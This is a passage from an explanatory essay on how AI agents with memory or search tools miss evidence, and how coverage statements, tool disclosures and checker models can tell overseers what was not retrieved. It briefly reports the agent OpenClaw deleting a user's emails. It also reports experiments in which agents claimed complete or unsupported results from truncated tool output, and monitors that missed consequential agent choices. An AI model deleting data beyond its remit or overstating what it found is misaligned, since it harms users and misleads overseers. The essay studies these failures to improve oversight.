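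Outdated records may be worse than irrelevant ones. Mishra and Mishra corrupted memory stores with outdated, contradictory or distracting records. Only the outdated records caused statistically clear harm, and only in one memory system. *MemConflict* (2026) found that retrieving more records could return the correct memory more often, but the benefit depended heavily on the system. The correct memory also had to rank above outdated and contradictory ones.

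Searching more often can remove needed evidence from the context. *DetouR* (2026) examined agents that merge the results of several searches into a context of ten passages. A common merging method gives a passage 1/(59 + r) points for each list in which it has rank r. If one well-chosen query ranks the heating note first and no other query finds it, the note gets 1/60, or 0.017 points. A plumber's old invoice that ranks tenth in two lists gets 2/69, or 0.029 points, and so ranks higher. In the paper's tests, after the first few searches, the merge discarded more needed passages than further searching added.

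Repantis, Singh and colleagues, in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure that penalizes indiscriminate retrieval. Bits-over-Random compares a search's success rate with the rate for the same number of records picked at random:

BoR = log₂(observed success rate / random success rate)

Each extra bit doubles the ratio of the search's success rate to that of random selection. In their example, a collection has 10,000 documents, ten of them relevant to each query, and a search succeeds if it finds at least one of the ten. One system returns 20 documents and succeeds 60% of the time, compared with about 2% for random selection, so it scores 4.92 bits. Another returns 100 documents and succeeds 70% of the time, but random selection of 100 documents succeeds about 9.6% of the time, so it scores only 2.87 bits. If a system doubles the number of records it returns without succeeding more often,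 it loses about one bit.

They also tested a classification task in which about 5% of the collection was relevant to each query. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 100 brought the search's success rate to 100%, but picking 100 items at random would have succeeded about 99% of the time. A language model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one retriever and from 68% to 58% with another. Each setting used 50 queries. Relevant records are usually much rarer in a memory store than in this task.

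However, Bits-over-Random is a poor guide to omission risk. Suppose one of the woman's 500 notes is decisive. A search that returns five notes and finds that note half the time scores 5.6 bits. A search that returns 50 notes and finds it 90% of the time scores only 3.2 bits, although it misses the note a fifth as often. A model that reads the whole store never misses the note but scores zero.

The logarithm also makes rare misses hard to see. Repantis and colleagues compared published results on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, for searches that returned 1,000 passages. BM25 had 85.7% recall and a newer system had 98.7%. Their scores differed by only 0.20 bits, although BM25 missed eleven times as many relevant passages (14.3% versus 1.3%).

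Penalizing extra records during training can also discourage useful searches. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) trained small agents to answer questions that required several documents. Adding precision to the reward reduced the average number of searches from 3.05 to 1.23 on one benchmark, and both recall and answer quality fell.

Omission risk has the opposite weakness, because it ignores evidence that reaches the model but goes unused. Suppose raising the cutoff from five to 50 increases the chance that a decisive note reaches the context from 80% to 90%, but lowers the chance that the model acts on it once it is there from 95% to 80%. The search misses half as many decisive notes, so omission risk falls if nothing else changes. Yet the agent acts on the note in only 72% of cases, down from 76%. A team choosing a cutoff therefore also needs to count utilization failures and the harm they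 cause.

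## Telling overseers what was not retrieved

An estimate of omission risk can help a team choose a cutoff or decide which actions need a second check, but the person approving a particular booking or payment needs to know about the evidence behind that decision. An agent can tell that person about its search, even though nobody can tell them what an unread record contains.

A coverage statement describes what the agent searched, when, how, and where it stopped. A recall estimate gives the share of needed records that searches of this kind usually find. A named missing item is a fact that the task needs but the search did not find.

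Suppose the boiler assistant thinks of a guarantee, searches for one, and still misses the heating note. It could send the woman this report before it books the plumber:

| Part of the report | Wording |
|---|---|
| Coverage statement | "I searched your 500 notes on 4 December at 10:14 for 'boiler service', 'local plumber' and 'boiler guarantee'. Each search scored every note and returned the top five. I read 11 different notes, then stopped. I did not search your email." |
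| Recall estimate | "In last week's audit of 300 requests, 80 depended on a stored note. The search found it for 68 of them (85%, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 92%)." |
| Named missing item | "I found nothing about whether the boiler is under guarantee or who may service it. Do you know?" |

Software can write the coverage statement from its own log, and the statement will be accurate even if the search was poor. But the statement gives the woman little idea whether any of the other 489 notes matter. The recall estimate needs a regular audit, and it averages over many kinds of request. If the search does well on direct questions and badly on indirect ones, 85% is too high for the boiler request.

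Only naming the missing item tells her what to check, and it may remind her of the installer's warning. But the agent has to think of guarantees before it can report that it found none. The wording also matters, because a search that finds no guarantee can't support the claim "You have no guarantee."

The retriever could also pass along the first lines of the notes just below the cutoff. In the original search the heating note ranked seventh, so a list of the next five would have shown it to her. This adds little overhead, but it only helps with notes that rank just below the cutoff. A note about a cat might rank 300th for a request about lilies, even though lilies are poisonous to cats.

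### Why the tool has to supply the facts

An agent can't write an accurate coverage statement unless its tools report what they left out. Zhang's *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* illustrates this with the question of how many accounts were reachable from a given account in March. The tool returns its default page of 100 rows but reports a total of 343.

Zhang allows the agent to make a claim only if it holds in every full result consistent with the tool's reply. The agent may report "343 accounts", but it may not say "No account in Ohio was reachable", even if none of the 100 rows mentions Ohio, because it hasn't seen the other 243. If 12 of the 100 rows meet some further condition, the true count could be anywhere from 12 to 255.

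Now suppose the tool returns the same 100 rows without the total. The reply would be the same whether 100 accounts matched or 343, so the most any model can safely claim is "at least 100". A better model might reasonably suspect a cap because 100 is a round number, and ask for the next page. But suspecting a cap doesn't reveal the total, and asking for more works only if the tool can return more. Zhang argues that better models can correct misreadings of what an interface shows but can't supply a fact about completeness that the interface omits.

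For text searches, Zhang proposes reporting recall and the version of the data searched with each result. Some fast approximate indexes are beginning to offer recall guarantees, but these cover only records lost by the index, so a search of the wrong place could still meet its guarantee. A total count of matches means little in similarity search, so a memory tool could instead report how many records it scored, how many it returned, and which filters it applied.

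Later steps also have to pass on the limits. If an agent filters a partial page and counts what is left, the count looks complete. Zhang proposes that every step pass on the limits of its input and that software block claims that exceed them, arguing that "a condition the consumer is free to ignore will be ignored". One drawback is that an exact total may require the database to scan far beyond the page it returns.

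### What agents do when tools disclose their limits

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested how much the wording of a tool's reply matters. The work began with a research assistant for the Pilsudski Institute in New York, whose digital archive holds 17,807 documents. One tool fetched at most 20 documents for a given year and began its reply with "Found 20 document(s)", though the archive had 4,772 matches for 1920. Another tool's reply read "Searched the FULL text" even when the search had stopped after a million characters.

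Jeffries took 40 fixed tool results and wrote two versions of each, one that left out key facts and one that stated them. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered a question from each version five times. The table shows how often the models made a claim that the evidence contradicted or couldn't support. It excludes eight cases that Jeffries used to refine the grading.

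| Fact missing from the reply | Unsupported claims, fact missing | Unsupported claims, fact stated |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search stopped | 100% | 8% |
| Total number of matches | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

In the last row, the user wanted a scan number that the reply didn't contain. Agents usually offered a document number instead, even when a label identified it as a document number.

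The repaired replies also included instructions on how to handle the new facts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. The 62% figure probably understates silent omission, because the grading rules allowed "The search found 20 documents", which is literally true but doesn't tell the user about the other 4,752.

Jeffries also wrote a prompt that has a coding agent audit a system's source code for such defects. In an old version of the archive's own system, the audit found the known defects that were still present and twelve more. It also found misleading replies in OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and the project has accepted a fix.

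A tool can report its limits correctly, but other software can then remove that report. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a deployed agent whose software cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results to their first 6,000 characters before the model read them. Among 742 calls with shortened results, one field reached the model in only 4.7% of calls, while another did in 99.3%. A total printed at the end of a long result could also be cut off, so it is safer at the top.

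Advice on what to do next may also help. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 518 occasions on which coding agents received a notice that a tool's output had been too long. When the notice suggested a next step, such as narrowing the query, the agents took such a step in their next action 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a notice without advice. Only 50 notices lacked advice, and they may have appeared in different situations from the rest.

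Unless they are notified of an omission, agents tend to report only the failures they can see. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, found that the agent generally disclosed a refused login or an unavailable service but often didn't mention that a tool might have truncated its results.

### Labels for evidence and rules for stopping

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes that developers list the evidence each task requires and have software label each item as the agent looks it up. The examples below apply these labels to the boiler.

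| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The lookup returned a value | The contracts folder holds the guarantee |
| Empty match | The lookup worked and found nothing | The contracts folder has no guarantee in it |
| Lookup error | The lookup failed | The contracts folder timed out |
| Stale | The value is too old to rely on | The only list of approved installers is three years old |

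If a required item is unresolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name the item. Abstaining means withholding the conclusion or action and explaining why, while escalating means passing the decision to a responsible person. Song distinguishes both from clarifying, which means asking what the user meant, as in "Which boiler?" If an agent confuses the three, overseers can't tell whether the problem was in the evidence, the risk or the request.

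Song also forbids software from turning a search with no matches, or an error, into "zero" or "no". This would stop a timeout from reaching the model as an empty list. A search with no matches can count as a real "no" only if the source is complete enough. For example, finding no match in a full register of guarantees could show that no guarantee exists, but finding none in 500 casual notes could not.

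The labels work better for databases than for memory search. A top-k search for a guarantee never comes back empty, so something has to judge whether any of the five boiler notes answers the question. The software could label the birdwatcher's old count of 27 species "resolved" if it had no sign of the later count of 32. Someone also has to put guarantees on the list of required evidence. Song illustrates the method with constructed cases and offers no controlled experiment.

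Another proposal is to give the agent an independent source to consult before it acts. The audit tool that Zhang and colleagues built into EpiSEM-Bench was such a source, and it reduced prohibited actions. But the researchers had hidden the facts themselves, so they knew which ones the tool should return, an advantage no real source has. For a memory store, the closest substitute is a model that reads every entry. Software could also require the check before high-stakes actions, so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to make it.

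### Search reports in medicine and law

Medical researchers already write coverage statements. In 2021 Melissa Rethlefsen and colleagues published PRISMA-S, a 16-item checklist for reporting the searches behind a systematic review, which tries to collect every study on a question. Researchers should name each database, copy out each search exactly as run, justify any limits, and give the date of each search and the number of records it found. They don't have to estimate recall, so a report can be complete even when the search was poor. The checklist is useful because a librarian can read the search, spot a missing synonym and run it again.

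Systematic reviews often omit search details that the PRISMA-S checklist requires. Rethlefsen and colleagues (2024) examined 453 database searches from 100 reviews. Only 22 searches (4.9%) reported all six of the checklist items they assessed, and the team could reproduce 47 (10.4%) to within 10% of the original number of results. An agent's software should report its searches more completely, since it can log queries, dates and counts automatically.

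US federal courts instead require a lawyer to sign each response to a discovery request, under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules and has no improper purpose, but not that the search found every relevant document.

Since 2015, Rule 34 has also required a party that objects to a request to state whether it is withholding documents because of the objection. The official notes let the party do this by stating the limits of its search, such as a date range. That is close to a coverage statement, and it gives the other side something specific to dispute.

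Judges have complained that lawyers neglect both rules. In *Mancia v. Mayflower* (2008), Judge Paul Grimm described Rule 26(g) as one of the least understood or followed rules of discovery. In *Fischer v. Forrest* (2017), Judge Andrew Peck issued a "wake-up call" to lawyers still using standard objections from before the 2015 change. These impressions from individual cases don't show how often lawyers comply.

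A signature given in good faith can also be wrong. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study sincerely signed off every search, even though the searches had low recall. Signing does give a person a reason to search carefully, because courts can punish a false signature. An agent faces no comparable penalty, so any certificate for its searches would have to come from the company that deploys it.

### Whether automated checkers can use the reports

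Companies often have a second model check an agent's answers, but that model can't detect the omission either if it sees only what the agent saw. Jeffries wrote false answers, such as a claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three models whether the tool's reply supported them. For the first three kinds of missing fact in the table above, the models accepted the false answers all 90 times when the reply omitted the fact and rejected them all 90 times when the reply included it.

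The question given to the checker also mattered. In a separate test, Jeffries had two models judge each of 46 false answers that agents had actually written.

| Question to the checker | Accepted, tool reply only | Accepted, missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A checker asked only whether the tool's reply supports an answer may reasonably ignore facts from outside that reply. To catch errors caused by missing facts, the checker needed those facts and a question broad enough to make it use them.

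Having all the evidence doesn't guarantee that a checker will notice a gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gave model judges the full transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. The main test used 293 notes with a fact removed and 202 with a fact added or altered. Each flawed note was paired with a correct version, and the score was the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note lower. Ties counted half, so guessing would score 0.5.

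Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts. In real use, a judge has no correct version of the note to compare with. When judging single notes, none of the eight could separate notes with omissions from complete ones at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The researchers tried telling the judge to look for omissions, changing the answer format, polling it eight times, rewording the prompt, and having software optimise the prompt. These mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged without making the flags more useful. Letting the judge reason before it answered helped more, raising its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes kept aside for testing.

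The largest gain came from replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a list of closed ones. A model first extracted the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether the note contained each one. This raised the score on the same smaller set to 0.79. When the researchers gave the original judge a similar list but still asked for one overall score, it reached only 0.63, so the separate verdicts produced most of the gain.

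How the researchers combined the verdicts also mattered, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1% on complete notes, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

The method is worse at detecting added or altered facts. The version that grades each fact's importance scored 0.66 on these errors, compared with 0.94 for the best of the eight ordinary judges. An invented symptom doesn't make any real fact absent, so a checklist of real facts doesn't catch it. A company using this method would need a separate check for inventions. A single long prompt that told the model to list and check the facts itself scored 0.98 on these errors, but it returned only a score, without identifying the missing fact as the checklist did.

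On real notes from commercial AI products, the checklist's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%, and the single prompt's from 6.2% to 44.2%. Some of those alarms may have been right, because the earlier review that found nothing wrong with the notes could have missed omissions. With a new cutoff, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the others. Neither method could reliably detect when a fact was missing from its proper section but mentioned elsewhere in the note.

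For an agent with a memory store, the equivalent of the transcript is the whole store. A checker that can't read the store can still use closed questions. It can list the facts the task requires, such as the boiler's guarantee status and the approved installer, and check whether the agent's context contains each one. The checker could then name the missing facts, but only those it had thought to list.

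More evidence would not fix every failure of oversight. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) traced why model monitors missed consequential choices in software projects. In two of their three tests, between 19% and 31% of the failures occurred because the system hadn't selected or shown the relevant evidence; in the third, none did. In all the other failures, the monitor had the evidence but misjudged it. Better selection may not have prevented all of the 19% to 31% either, since a monitor might also have misjudged the missing evidence.

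### What people do with warnings

Overseers can in principle read an agent's whole log, but few will. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh, who observed a computational biology laboratory, recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning the few cues that let a person recognise a problem in time to act. They also warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

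Older experiments support that warning. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a mostly reliable automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed the event more often than students without it, although the instruments showed the event to both groups. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. An agent that usually names missing items could cause the same problem, because a user may assume nothing is missing when the agent reports nothing.

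Too many warnings can lead people to ignore them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Many of those decisions were probably right, because many alerts didn't matter for the patient. But the habit of overriding alerts can carry over to the ones that do matter. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

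People don't ignore every warning, though. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past at most a quarter of the warnings about malicious sites. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, so whether people heed a warning may depend on its design, or on who uses each browser, as well as on its subject.

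None of these studies tested reports about missed memories, but their results suggest keeping coverage statements where users can open them and interrupting only when a missing item could change an action with serious or irreversible consequences. The boiler question would qualify, because the woman can answer it in a few seconds and would lose the guarantee if the booking were wrong. If every restaurant suggestion carried a note that "some memories may not have been searched", users would soon stop noticing it. A team could test this by deliberately withholding some memories from retrieval and comparing how often users act on correct warnings with how often they act on false ones.

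### What assistants show their users

Consumer assistants have shown users parts of a coverage statement. In September 2025 Simon Willison compared how Claude and ChatGPT used past conversations. Claude searched old chats through tool calls that appeared in the conversation, so users could see when it searched and what it searched for. ChatGPT automatically added a summary of earlier chats to the model's context, with no visible search. It also kept a separate list of saved memories that users could read and delete. Both assistants' memory features have changed since then.

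A visible search lets a user notice a poor query, and a list of saved memories lets her correct a wrong memory. Neither provides an estimate of recall or identifies facts that the search missed. If the boiler assistant had displayed its search, the woman would have seen the query and the five notes it returned, but she would still have had to remember the guarantee herself.
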